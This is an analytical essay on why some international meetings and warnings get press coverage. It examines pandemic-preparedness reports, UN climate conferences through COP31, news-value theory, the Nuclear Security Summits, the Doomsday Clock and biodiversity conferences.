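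The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations (IHR)* lists the committee's three conclusions. First, the regulations had made the world better prepared, but many states had not yet built the basic capacities the regulations required. Second, WHO had performed well in many ways, with some shortcomings, and the committee found no evidence of wrongdoing. Third, the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic". The evidence included a survey in which only 10% of 128 responding states had fully established the required capacities, according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011).

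The press focused mostly on the second conclusion. H1N1 had been milder than expected, and critics, including the Council of Europe and the medical journal BMJ, had accused WHO of relying on advisers with ties to vaccine makers. On the day the draft appeared, the Associated Press ran its story under the headline *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (Cheng, 2011), while CIDRAP reported in its headline that the committee had defended WHO. Both headlines were about WHO's conduct rather than the next pandemic.

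The warning still reached readers. Cheng mentioned in the first sentence that tens of millions could die in a severe outbreak, and later quoted the committee's conclusion. VietNamNet opened its report on the committee's last meeting, at the end of March, by stating that the world was ill-prepared. The dispute over WHO's conduct probably helped, because it gave reporters a reason to read the technical review of health regulations that contained the warning.

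The draft review had been public for about ten weeks when the Assembly took it up in May. A committee of member states approved it in the same week as a plan to reform WHO's finances. Saez's (2011) long report for a specialist news service, *WHO Reform Mandate, Pandemic Report Clear Hurdles*, gave most of its space to the reforms, particularly a proposed World Health Forum that campaigners feared would give companies too much influence, and half a sentence to the finding that the world was ill-prepared. The Assembly then commended the committee's work and urged member states to support all 15 of its recommendations, as WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response* records.

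States acted on some of the committee's recommendations. It had asked for an agreement on sharing influenza viruses and vaccines, and the same Assembly endorsed one. The committee had also proposed an emergency fund of at least $100 million. WHO had a contingency fund by 2019, but its finances were so uncertain that the Board was still asking for $100 million a year to sustain it. Five years after the H1N1 outbreak, in an interview for CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, the committee's chairman said that the world was better prepared, "but it's not adequate". The 2011 review is the clearest case of a warning that the press reported and governments formally accepted, but only partly acted on in the more than eight years before COVID-19.

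### The Global Health Security Index

A second scheduled warning followed the Board's report within weeks. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, assessed individual countries and concluded that "no country is fully prepared for epidemics or pandemics" (quoted in Broughton, 2021, *Are we prepared for another pandemic?*). Unlike a general report, an index gives every national newspaper its own country's score to write about, but it is not established how many did so in 2019, or for how long. Broughton's article appeared nearly two years later, so it shows that the index was remembered once the pandemic had proved it relevant, but it is not evidence of how the index was first received. At most, it can be concluded that two expert groups delivered much the same message in the autumn of 2019, which made the second less of a surprise.

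### Health assemblies and the news about epidemics

There appears to be no published count of press articles about the World Health Assembly before 2020. Reporters could attend the meeting, and WHO sometimes gave them more to cover than speeches. During the Assembly of May 2010, for instance, Fineberg held a press briefing in Geneva about his review, which had only just begun (WHO (2010)). Better evidence comes from research on epidemics, which shows when news organisations report on infectious disease.

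The Assembly met as usual in May 2016, while Zika was an international emergency. *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States* tracked mentions of the virus on television and in web news that year, along with views of related Wikipedia pages. Both coverage and page views had two distinct peaks, and neither coincided with the Assembly. The first came in early February, when WHO raised an international alert, and the second in August, during the Olympic Games in Rio de Janeiro. Page views closely followed the news, with a correlation of 0.74 for web stories and 0.80 for television, so the American public was apparently paying attention at the same times as the press.

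The Olympics, like the World Health Assembly, were a scheduled event, so a fixed date does not in itself keep a subject out of the news. The Games put famous athletes at risk and might have sent infected travellers home to other countries, whereas the Assembly brought together health officials to discuss policy. WHO also made news, but with an emergency alert rather than its yearly meeting. The study covers one disease in one country, and two large peaks could hide a small rise between them in May.

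The New York Times's coverage of mad cow disease, West Nile virus and avian flu rose with newly identified cases and government actions. *Diseases Neglected by the Media in Espírito Santo, Brazil in 2011–2012* found that news about dengue, a mosquito-borne fever, often peaked while epidemics were growing, and that the press ran about ten articles for every death. *Dengue Fever Surveillance in India Using Text Mining in Public Media* found that the number of articles fell abruptly after an outbreak peaked.

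Newspapers published many stories about infectious disease when people were falling ill. *Coverage of Epidemics in American Newspapers* (2018) analysed 5,006 articles from leading US papers on the H1N1, Ebola and Zika epidemics. That total cannot be compared directly with the dozen or so stories about the Board's report, which appeared over three days rather than many months.

Governments behave in much the same way. In its article on the Board's report, Quartz recalled that the United States appointed an Ebola "czar" and spent billions of dollars after the disease reached the country in 2014. The Assembly's routine work on preparedness lacked the same urgency because there were no patients. It is therefore the most likely of these cases to have gone unreported in the general press, although this is a judgement based on how editors treated outbreaks, not on a count of articles.

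## Why climate conferences produce a yearly peak in coverage

The yearly UN climate conference increases press coverage of climate change. The best evidence comes from Germany, where Lochner, Stechemesser and Wenz (2024), in *Climate summits and protests have a strong impact*, examined more than 90,000 newspaper articles on climate change from 1990 to 2021. The conferences increased coverage more, and for longer, than any other kind of event in the study.

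### How the German study isolated the effect of a conference

Lochner and his co-authors collected about nine million articles from nine outlets, including national weeklies such as Die Zeit and Der Spiegel and regional dailies such as the Berliner Morgenpost. They counted an article as about climate change if it contained at least one term from a list. They calculated climate change's share of coverage for each outlet and each week. The average share was 1.56%, ranging from 0.66% at the Hamburger Abendblatt to 2.79% at Die Zeit.

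They also built a calendar of events, scoring each week 1 if a COP began in it and 0 if not. They made similar lists for G7 and G8 summits, German climate laws, climate protests, heat waves and extreme rainfall in Germany, and reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much the share of climate articles rose or fell around each kind of event.

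The model is a distributed-lag panel regression with fixed effects. A panel follows several outlets over time. The fixed effects compare each outlet with itself, so Die Zeit's greater interest in the climate does not distort the result, and they adjust for unusual years such as the first year of COVID-19. The distributed lag gives a separate estimate for every week from three weeks before an event to five weeks after it, which shows when attention starts to rise and when it fades. The model also controls for other news that might have coincided with a conference, including elections, storms abroad and the Oscar for the film *An Inconvenient Truth*.

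The case that conferences cause news coverage is stronger than the case that protests do. Governments set the date of a COP well in advance, so a burst of climate news cannot cause one, though it might well prompt a protest. The time of year is a more serious alternative explanation, because the conferences usually take place in the last months of the year, but the results held with seasonal controls.

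The model cannot fully separate a conference's effect on coverage from that of publications other organisations release around the same time, so the estimated effect of a COP probably includes some articles about those publications. In early November 2025, for example, the UN issued its annual report on the gap between countries' climate promises and their policies a few days before that year's COP opened. The press connected the two, according to *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025), a monthly summary from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder.

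### The size and duration of the effect

In the week a conference opened, the share of articles about climate rose by 0.80 percentage points, about half of the 1.56% average (an attention lift of roughly 1.5). The standard error was 0.13 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Coverage began to rise the week before, was highest during the two weeks of the conference, and stayed above normal for two weeks afterwards.

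Over those five weeks, the weekly increases add up to 2.6 percentage points. A newspaper that prints 1,000 articles a week would normally have about 16 on climate change. It would print eight more climate articles in the opening week, and 26 more over the whole five weeks.

| Event | Increase in the share of climate articles (percentage points) | Extra climate articles for each extra article about the event |
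|---|---|---|
| UN climate conference | 0.80 in the opening week; 2.6 over five weeks | 1.03 |
| IPCC report | 0.61 in the week of publication; 1.1 over two weeks | 1.31 |
| Extreme rainfall in Germany | 0.88 over two weeks | 0.62 |
| German climate law | 0.14 in the week of the decision; 0.53 over four weeks | 1.73 |
| Climate protest | 0.17 in the week of the protest; 0.49 over four weeks | 3.34 |
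| G7 or G8 summit | 0.27 in the week of the summit | 0.17 |
| Heat wave in Germany | 0.23 in the week of the heat wave | 0.18 |

In its first week, an IPCC report had about three-quarters of a conference's effect on coverage. They differed more in how long the effect lasted. Coverage of the report soon faded, as did coverage of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's 2019 report, while the conference kept producing news.

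The last column of the table shows what Lochner and colleagues call the climate attention ratio. It is above 1 when an event led to climate articles that did not mention the event, and below 1 when many articles about the event did not mention climate change. Heat waves are the deadliest weather extremes in Germany, but they added little to climate coverage because most reports about them did not mention climate change.

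For conferences, the ratio of additional climate coverage to additional coverage of the event itself was almost exactly 1, so the meetings apparently did little to encourage wider reporting on climate change. For protests the ratio was above 3, and Lochner suggests in *Protests spark media attention about climate change* that they may prompt journalists to write about climate change more generally. The protest figure calls for caution, though, because an article counted as protest coverage only if it named a protest group and contained both a protest term and a climate term. This strict definition misses some reports about protests, which raises the ratio.

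The estimates are also for single events. Most years have only one COP but can have many weeks with protests, so protests could add as much coverage over a year even though each one adds far less.

These findings cover only German newspapers. The nine outlets have a combined readership of more than 12 million, but the study did not include television, and its word search counted a passing mention the same as a full report. Germany may also be unusual in some ways. Lochner and colleagues cite earlier research by Schäfer and others on Australia, Germany and India, which found that UN conferences affected coverage in all three countries but extreme weather did so only in Germany. The finding about conferences therefore seems more likely to apply elsewhere than the finding about the weather.

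### When the peak became regular

German newspapers already covered climate change more during conferences in the 1990s. Between 1992 and 2001, a COP raised the share of climate articles by 0.56 points in its opening week, and it was the only kind of event with a clear positive effect in that decade. The effect was similar between 2002 and 2011, at 0.51 points, then almost tripled to 1.4 points between 2012 and 2021.

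Ordinary climate coverage grew over the same period, so the number of points may overstate how much the lift increased. The German press also had a particular reason to notice the early conferences, since Berlin hosted the first one in 1995. A ten-year average can hide conferences that the press barely noticed.

Nine newspapers in seven countries, including the Guardian, the New York Times, the Times of India and the Vientiane Times of Laos, published 446 articles about the 2009 Copenhagen conference, COP15, from two days before it began to four days after it ended. The Times of India published 141 of them, and the Vientiane Times published nine. COP14, a year earlier, received less coverage in these papers than any other COP counted between 2004 and 2009.

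COP14 and the Copenhagen conference were held at the same time of year and in much the same format, with ministers arriving in the second week, so the date cannot explain the difference in coverage. Heads of state came to Copenhagen, where governments were supposed to conclude a new climate agreement that COP14 had helped prepare. The preparation was important, because delegates arrived in Copenhagen with about 200 pages of negotiating text that two years of talks had failed to settle, but few readers would have known much about those talks.

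Other climate meetings received less coverage. The same papers often ignored international conferences on renewable energy, although many ministers attended them. Three articles covered a ministerial dialogue that grew out of the 2005 G8 summit. Some papers reported the launch of new groupings, such as the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, but published almost nothing about their later sessions. Coverage was consistently higher when heads of state attended or governments were starting something new.

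The presence of leaders does not guarantee attention to the climate either, when they meet to discuss something else. In the German study, G7 and G8 summits lowered the share of climate articles by 0.18 points between 1992 and 2001, probably because other subjects on the agenda displaced climate change. Between 2012 and 2021, when climate change was more prominent at the summits, they raised the share by 0.79 points.

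Negotiators also meet in Bonn in the middle of each year to prepare for the next COP. There appears to be no published count of articles about these sessions, and the German model treated them as ordinary weeks. They probably get little coverage because they normally have neither heads of state nor a final decision, but this is an inference from the other meetings.

German coverage peaked on average around the yearly climate conferences from the 1990s, but individual conferences could still get little coverage in the late 2000s. The peak became consistently large only in the 2010s.

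### The record around Glasgow

MeCCO's data cover more countries than the German study, but its method is simpler. The project monitors 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries, according to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2024). It counts items that contain "climate change" or "global warming", or the equivalent in 13 other languages. Its main figures are article counts, not shares of all articles.

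US coverage of climate change reached an all-time high in October and November 2021, around the Glasgow conference, COP26. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Climate change news coverage reached all-time high, language to describe it shifting* reports that worldwide coverage was the highest since the two months around the Copenhagen conference in 2009. President Biden attended COP26, and his government had made it a priority. The pandemic had also delayed the conference by a year, and the journalist Chris Mooney suggests that reporters may have had a lot of pent-up energy by the time it began (*The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, 2025).

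Newspaper coverage of climate change rose by 22% from September to October 2021 as the Glasgow conference approached. It stayed at about the same level in November, according to MeCCO's *The real mask-to-mask climate negotiations* (2021). Using October as the baseline would therefore make it look as if the conference had no effect on coverage.

Comparing November with the same month a year earlier, by contrast, overstates the conference's effect. Coverage was 81% higher than in November 2020, when there was no conference. But October's coverage rose even more, by 114%, although nearly all of that month came before the opening. Much of the increase must therefore have been a recovery from 2020, when the pandemic had pushed climate change out of the news.

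### The decline since 2021

Coverage has fallen every year since 2021. It dropped by 11% in 2022, which was still the second-highest year on record, according to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2022). It fell by 16% in 2024. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) reports a further fall of 14% in 2025, which left coverage 38% below its 2021 level. These figures imply a fall of only about 4% in 2023, so most of the decline came in 2024 and 2025.

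Some of the decline may be due to the method. Shrinking newspapers publish fewer articles on everything, and a raw count does not show whether a drop reflects this or a loss of interest in the climate. Reporters may also write about "net zero" or clean energy without using either of MeCCO's search terms. Mike Schäfer of the University of Zurich told Mooney in 2025 that he would not overestimate the decline, partly because coverage was still above the levels before 2020. But worldwide coverage for the whole of 2025 was lower than in 2007, 2008, 2009 and 2019.

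According to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever*, the media watchdog FAIR also found a downward trend in US coverage when it searched for "climate change" in Media Cloud, a database of online news.

Yearly coverage can fall without the conference peak weakening. The table gives MeCCO's worldwide newspaper figures for three Novembers.

| Conference | Compared with October | Compared with the previous November |
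|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | about the same | up 81% |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | up 24% | up 10% |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | up 23% | down 24% |

The figures for 2024 come from MeCCO's *Get ahead of the game* (2024). The 10% increase on the previous November is partly due to the timing of COP28, which opened on 30 November 2023 and received most of its coverage in December.

The Belém conference raised worldwide coverage above October's level by almost exactly the same proportion as the Baku conference had a year earlier. But October coverage was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, according to MeCCO's *A crucial turning point* (2025), so the peak was also lower.

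A monthly average also understates the effect of a meeting that lasts less than two weeks. COP30 officially ran from 10 to 21 November. If all the articles above October's rate had appeared on those 12 days, the attention lift during the conference would have been about 1.7. This is close to the German estimate, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

### Where the peak disappeared

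The change in coverage varied widely by region. In November 2025, coverage rose by 48% from the previous month in Latin America, where Brazil was the host, and by 25% in the European Union. It fell by 9% in Africa and by 42% in the Middle East. Location also seems to have mattered in earlier years, since coverage in Africa and in Central and South America peaked around COP27 in Egypt in 2022, not around the Glasgow conference.

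Coverage in the United States did not peak. Five leading newspapers published 362 articles mentioning climate change in November 2025, fewer than in any other month that year except May. Mooney, whose analysis MeCCO quotes, calls this a clear departure from the usual pattern. He suggests that the Trump administration's decision not to send a delegation may have made the conference seem less urgent and removed some possible stories, but he puts more weight on general weariness with the subject. No US television network sent reporters to Belém, according to Covering Climate Now's *COP30 Moves Ahead Without the US*.

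MeCCO nevertheless recorded a 9% rise for North America. Its regional count combines the five US papers with three Canadian ones, and the US total fell, so the Canadian papers must have accounted for the rise. Canada had its own major climate story that month, a disputed agreement between the federal government and Alberta on an oil pipeline to the Pacific coast. Even the small regional increase may therefore have had little to do with Belém.

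### Attendance and coverage at COP31

COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, may be the largest climate conference so far. The UN's provisional lists show 92,934 people registered to attend in person, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026). The previous record was just over 80,000, at COP28 in Dubai. The Antalya total includes 18,812 government delegates, 13,388 observers from bodies such as campaign groups and UN agencies, and 3,645 members of the media.

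The comparison overstates Antalya's relative size because Turkey registered 14,285 people as guests of the host country, compared with 4,202 in Dubai and 1,324 in Belém. Without its host-country guests, Antalya's total would be about 78,600. The final figure will probably be lower than the registered total, because the UN counts only people who collect a badge.

Recent climate conferences have drawn tens of thousands of additional participants, but evidently not more journalists. COP31 drew nearly 4,000 journalists, according to the Turkish government (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 draws nearly 4,000 journalists to Antalya*, 2026), slightly more than the UN's provisional figure. Copenhagen had about 4,000 in 2009.

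Accreditation did not give reporters access to everything, either. Bianet's *COP31 Leaders’ Summit opens amid accreditation crisis* (2026) reported that the organisers admitted about 20 journalists, chosen to represent different regions, to the leaders' summit on 11 and 12 November, plus those travelling with the leaders. Other reporters had to watch a livestream. The UN's media team told Bianet that earlier conferences had similar restrictions, so limited access to the leaders has evidently not prevented heavy coverage.

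More heads of government probably attended the 2026 summit in Antalya than the 2025 summit in Belém. Leaders from more than 30 countries attended the opening in Belém, while organisers expected 91 in Antalya, according to Semblen's *COP31 UN Climate Summit in Antalya, Türkiye* (2026), a page that compares news reports. If leaders matter as much to coverage as the record from 2004 to 2009 suggests, the November peak should have been larger in 2026, but no MeCCO figure for that month is known yet. By 1 December, Semblen had collected 178 articles and posts from 50 sources, only eight of them US outlets. This is a rough sign that American interest was still low, but Semblen's selection is not a representative sample of the press.

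The conference overran by two days and ended in open disagreement. At least 32 countries, including Britain and the members of the European Union, rejected the host's proposed "Antalya pact" because it did not mention fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) describes extensive coverage worldwide, in which many commentators called the meeting a failure. Some wrongly reported that it had produced no agreement, although governments had adopted many other decisions.

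After Antalya, the Australian and the Indian newspaper the Hindu published editorials on what had gone wrong, and Le Monde ran an opinion article on the limits of consensus. The nuclear review conference had also ended without adopting its main text six months earlier, so failure alone cannot explain why Antalya drew so much more comment.

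## How the design of a meeting decides whether it makes news

The way governments set up the nuclear conference in New York and the climate conference in Antalya may explain part of the gap in coverage between them, because it affects who attends and how much reporters have to write about.

### What editors look for

Researchers call the features that make an editor judge an event worth reporting "news values". Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, drew up the best-known list while studying how four Norwegian newspapers presented crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They compared an editor to someone scanning a radio dial crowded with stations, and asked which signals would catch their attention.

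Eight of Galtung and Ruge's twelve factors follow from this comparison. An event is more likely to become news if it unfolds between one issue of a newspaper and the next, is big enough to notice, has one clear meaning, and is familiar or relevant to the audience. It also helps if the event fits what people expect or want, but is unexpected or rare within those limits. A subject already in the news tends to stay there, and an editor who wants a balanced page will accept a weaker story of a kind that is in short supply. They added four factors that they expected to hold at least in the West. Events get more coverage if they involve powerful countries or powerful people, if reporters can explain them as the acts of particular individuals, and if their consequences are bad.

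According to Galtung and Ruge, an event is more likely to become news the more of these factors it has, but one factor can make up for the lack of another. Galtung later gave the example of a royal birth. In TRANSCEND's *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later* (2020), he argued that elite people in elite countries can make news even when the event is happy, whereas most people in poor countries appear in the news only after a disaster or a war.

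Galtung and Ruge drew up the list by reasoning rather than by watching journalists at work. For *What is news?* (2016), Harcup and O'Neill, both former journalists, read 711 lead stories from the news pages of ten British newspapers in November 2014 and agreed on which news values each story contained. Bad news appeared in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49%, and powerful people or organisations in 30%. Only 19% contained good news. Based on these results, they extended their earlier list of ten values to 15 by adding conflict, drama, exclusivity, striking pictures or sound, and the likelihood that readers would share a story online.

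These percentages cover only what editors printed, and there is no matching figure for what they rejected. If 62% of the rejected events were also bad news, bad news gave a story no advantage. Harcup and O'Neill also acknowledge that a reporter can write up an ordinary event so that it looks surprising or full of conflict. News values are therefore better at explaining why a particular meeting was easy or hard to report than at predicting how many articles it will get.

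### A meeting's path through a newsroom

If a national newspaper editor knows a year ahead when the next NPT Review Conference will take place, coverage is easy to plan but the event is no surprise. Galtung and Ruge observed that regular, institutional events attract much less attention than unexpected ones, and added that summit planners probably know this.

The editor then has to decide whether to send a reporter. Four weeks in New York is expensive, and the Associated Press will report the opening and the close anyway. Harcup and O'Neill cite Allern, who argued that newsrooms are less likely to pursue costly stories and more likely to use ready-made material, such as a good press release. An editor with a correspondent already at the UN might assign the first and last days and leave the rest to the agencies.

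Reporters covering the conference need a person to write about, a conflict and a result. On the opening day of the 2026 conference, two governments already at war quarreled over Iran's vice-presidency, which gave reporters a conflict. For most of the next three weeks, delegates negotiated over wording, and a reporter covering a subsidiary body would have had trouble saying what had changed since the day before.

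A finished story still has to compete with the day's other news. Galtung and Ruge expected that when the foreign pages were already full, the next foreign story would have to be more newsworthy to get in. Luck matters too, because a planned article can fall through at the last minute and leave room for one the editor had discarded. On the final evening of the nuclear conference, the editor hears that governments have failed to agree, as nearly everyone predicted, and runs a few paragraphs of agency copy or nothing.

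An editor's decision about whether a meeting is news depends partly on choices the meeting's organisers made long before. Few editors would describe their work this way. Harcup and O'Neill report that journalists often answer "Because it just is!" when asked why something is news.

### Six choices that organisers make

Meeting less often does not appear to bring more coverage. The climate conferences are held every year and get far more than the nuclear review meetings, which are held every five. Yearly meetings may have an advantage because a newspaper can keep a reporter who knows the subject, and readers may remember what happened last time. After five years, the newspaper and its readers may both have to start again.

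A long meeting loses coverage mainly when nothing is completed along the way. Galtung and Ruge pointed out that newspapers ignore the building of a dam but report its inauguration, and a four-week negotiation is similarly hard to report while it is under way. Climate conferences last about two weeks but keep producing news, partly because leaders usually speak near the beginning and ministers bargain near the end.

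A president attracts reporters regardless of the subject, and also makes their work easier. Galtung and Ruge noted that one interview is enough for a story about a person, whereas a story about a political or economic structure takes many. Rank matters more to some newspapers than to others. Powerful people or organisations featured in 33 of the Guardian's 73 lead stories in the British sample, but in only six of the Sun's 66. Leaders also tend to attend meetings where there is something important to decide, so it is hard to tell how much of the coverage is due to their presence and how much to the decision.

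When negotiations are closed, reporters cannot describe or quote them first-hand, and they have no way to check what delegates tell them afterwards. They can still cover the meeting if participants are willing to talk, as diplomats were in the last days of the 2010 nuclear conference. The meeting in Antalya also received coverage despite limits on access to the leaders. Access probably matters most for meetings that have little else to attract a reporter.

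When a meeting has a fixed deadline, reporters know when to expect a result, and the negotiation can become dramatic. But a deadline creates little suspense if people already know how the meeting will end. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) describes the latest nuclear conference as part of a deadlock that had lasted 16 years.

Galtung and Ruge expected events with one clear meaning to get more coverage than events with many possible interpretations. A pledge by a named country is easy to report, while a reporter covering a revised paragraph has to explain the previous version. Even agreement can be hard to report. According to Maitre's commentary for the European Leadership Network, proposals to keep meaningful human control over nuclear weapons attracted broad support in New York in 2026. But the meeting produced no final document, so there was no decision to report.

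### The Nuclear Security Summits

Four nuclear meetings between 2010 and 2016 had nearly all the features that reporters like. President Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington on 12 and 13 April 2010, to persuade governments to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders and representatives of 47 countries came. Apart from United Nations meetings, it was the largest gathering of world leaders in the United States since 1948.

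The summit was among the biggest American news stories of its week. Pew Research Center's *Wall Street, Nukes and a Volcano Top the News* (2010) measured how much space or airtime 52 US newspapers, websites, and television and radio outlets gave to each subject. From 12 to 18 April, nuclear policy received 7% of the coverage, almost all of it about the summit. Only the economy, at 16%, clearly received more. A volcanic eruption in Iceland, which closed airports across Europe, also received 7%.

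The summit's share of coverage is a more useful figure here than its attention lift, which depends on the week chosen as the baseline. Compared with the week before, when nuclear weapons already filled 6% of the news (Pew Research Center, 2010), the lift was only about 1.2. But coverage that week was unusually high because Obama announced a new nuclear weapons policy on 6 April and signed an arms treaty with Russia's president on 8 April, and some of the coverage looked ahead to the summit. A quieter baseline week would give a much higher lift.

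The summits gave reporters results to cover as well as leaders to photograph. Chile, Ukraine and Canada agreed to give up stocks of enriched uranium, and Pew found that such announcements drove much of the coverage. The organisers had arranged for governments to bring national commitments, known as "house gifts", and at later summits groups of countries also offered joint pledges, or "gift baskets", as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Participation and commitments were voluntary, and the summits did not set up a new treaty system. A government could therefore announce a commitment on the day even if others would not join it, whereas a consensus outcome document needs every government's agreement.

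The NPT Review Conference opened in New York three weeks after the Washington summit and faced much stronger competition for coverage. In the conference's opening week, a failed car bombing in Times Square took up 25% of the news and an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico took up 20%, according to Pew Research Center's *A Failed Terror Attack Tops a Grim Week of News* (2010). The economy accounted for another 13%, according to RBR (2010), a broadcasting trade publication. Together, these three stories filled 58% of the news, compared with 30% for the top three in the week of the summit. In the week the conference closed, the oil spill alone filled 38%, according to Pew Research Center's *Oil Spill Coverage Engulfs the Media* (2010).

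There is no known Pew figure for the conference. It probably received much less coverage than the summit. Other news in those weeks explains part of the difference, but how large a part is unknown. Obama's summit was also lucky to end the day before the volcano's main eruption, which took up 22% of news coverage from 16 to 18 April.

The summit also shows that tight control over reporters does not necessarily reduce attention, though it may redirect it. Obama's handling of the media there attracted 13% of the links posted by bloggers that week, the same proportion as the volcano and the plane crash that killed Poland's president, according to Pew Research Center's *A Volcano, a Plane Crash and Obama vs. the Press* (2010). For the 2016 summit in Washington, the US government offered broadcasters free video of official events, along with a press centre and rooms where delegations could brief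 reporters (Nuclear Security Summit's *Media Logistics*). A small newsroom could therefore cover a summit at little expense.

The later summits kept the same form. World Nuclear News' *World leaders renew nuclear pledges* reported that leaders from 53 countries met in Seoul for two days in 2012 and unanimously agreed a communiqué. TSNN's *Upgraded Technology, Detailed Planning, Teamwork Led to Successful Hosting* reported that the 2014 summit in The Hague hosted 58 world leaders and 3,000 journalists. Peace Palace Library's *Nuclear Security Summit 2014* gave the same numbers before the event, so they may be the organisers' estimates. If the journalist estimate was about right, a two-day nuclear summit drew about three-quarters as many journalists as the Antalya climate conference. Comparable figures for coverage of the last three summits are not available, and American editors may have been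 less interested in the two held abroad.

A heavily covered summit does not necessarily keep its subject prominent. In Bergstrom's survey of editorials and articles from 2001 to 2013, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2015), less than 10% were about nuclear terrorism. Most of those years came before the first summit, so the figure cannot show whether interest rose in 2010. It does suggest that two summits were not enough to make nuclear terrorism a regular subject for editorial writers.

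The tone of the coverage also disappointed some specialists. After the 2016 summit, Rofer (2016) complained in *Coverage of Nuclear Security Summit presents confusing message* that many reports dwelt on the fear of nuclear terrorism and said less about what governments were doing to prevent it. Galtung and Ruge would have predicted this, since an attack is sudden and bad, while securing uranium is slow and good. The summits are an imperfect match for the NPT conference because a terrorist with a bomb is easier to imagine than a breach of Article VI, and governments disagree much less about stopping such a terrorist.

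### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock gets heavy coverage even though no heads of government take part. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has used the Clock since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. Midnight stands for catastrophe. A board of experts sets the time each year, and on 27 January 2026 it chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that this was four seconds closer than the year before, and that expiring nuclear treaties were among the reasons.

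The best available figure for coverage of the Doomsday Clock is nearly 12,000 media stories in the days after the January 2023 announcement, when the Clock moved to 90 seconds to midnight. *89 Seconds to Midnight* (2025), a page by Physicians for Social Responsibility, a campaign group that promotes the Clock, gives this figure without explaining the count. The total probably includes many copies of the same agency stories. The Clock also set a new record that year, and there is no known count for 2024, when it did not move, or for 2026. Even if only a tenth of the stories were separate reports, that would be far more than the dozen or so outlets known to have covered the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's report in 2019. But the two figures come from very different searches, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

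Readers also seek out the statement that accompanies the Clock. It gets more than a million views each year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2024 Annual Report*. By comparison, the magazine's most-read article of 2024, on the number of people killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had 385,000 views that year.

The Bulletin makes the announcement easy to report. Its newsletter of 5 January 2026, reposted in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 5.1.26* (2026), gave the date and hour of the event three weeks ahead and named a Nobel laureate, the journalist Maria Ressa, who would help unveil the new time. CTV News' *‘Doomsday Clock’ closer to midnight than ever before* (2026) used an Associated Press photograph of experts standing beside the Clock, already set to 85 seconds. If the caption's date of 23 January is right, the agency had the picture four days before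 the public announcement.

The Doomsday Clock also gets coverage because its setting is a number. A reporter can compare it with last year's, say whether the danger has grown, and write a headline without explaining a treaty. Governments sometimes react, which gives newspapers a second story. After the 2023 announcement, Reuters ran one headlined "Kremlin expresses alarm over 'Doomsday Clock'", which appears in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2023 Doomsday Clock mentions*. The Monitoring Board's estimate of up to 80 million deaths was also striking, but reporters had no earlier figure to compare it with, and it was not going to change the following year.

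The Clock gets good coverage even though it is an annual ritual with a familiar message, which should make it less newsworthy, going by Galtung and Ruge's remark about regular events. Harcup and O'Neill's findings help explain this, since the Clock combines bad news with a strong image and usually some doubt about where the hands will be. The Bulletin also avoids the main risk of a diplomatic conference because its board always produces a result and no government can block it.

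The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now considers climate change, biological threats and new technologies as well as nuclear weapons when it sets the Clock. In 2026, its board called for action on both fossil fuels and nuclear arsenals, according to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*. An unknown share of the 12,000 stories in 2023 may therefore have said little about nuclear weapons. A single number makes the announcement easy to report, but newspapers can also print the time without the reasons for it.

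### Biodiversity conferences

The UN's biodiversity conferences have much the same format as its climate conferences, with the parties to a global treaty meeting for about two weeks to agree a text. If that format were enough to attract the press, the biodiversity conferences should be well covered too. In *Our House Is Burning*, Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues (2018) compared coverage of climate change and biodiversity in 12 newspapers from the United States, Canada and Britain between 1991 and 2016. They searched a news database for terms such as "climate change" and "global warming" for the first subject and "biodiversity" and "endangered species" for the second, and removed articles that appeared in both sets of results.

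Climate change received 3.3 times as much coverage over the whole period. The two subjects received about equal coverage before 2000, but by 2016 climate change had up to eight times as many articles.

Legagneux and colleagues then compared the months in which coverage peaked with a list of 66 events they had drawn up beforehand, including major conferences. Events on the list matched 14 of the 17 climate peaks but only five of the 15 biodiversity peaks. If the 66 events all fell in different months, they would cover about a fifth of the 312 months in the study and would match about three biodiversity peaks and three or four climate peaks by chance. The events therefore matched far more climate peaks than expected by chance, but only slightly more biodiversity peaks.

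A lack of research does not explain the difference in coverage. Research on climate and biodiversity grew throughout the period, although climate research grew faster after 2006. Climate coverage tended to rise with research funding and publications, but biodiversity coverage was almost unrelated to either.

Legagneux and colleagues suggest several other reasons why climate change gets more coverage than biodiversity. Climate policy can be summed up as limiting warming to 1.5 or 2°C, whereas biodiversity had no comparable target. Species loss often looks like a local problem, and each case has its own cause. Climate change also had a famous advocate in Al Gore, and a public dispute over whether humans were responsible. The UN's climate science panel is more than 20 years older than its biodiversity counterpart. Climate coverage took off only 10 to 15 years after the climate panel began, so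 the gap might narrow with time.

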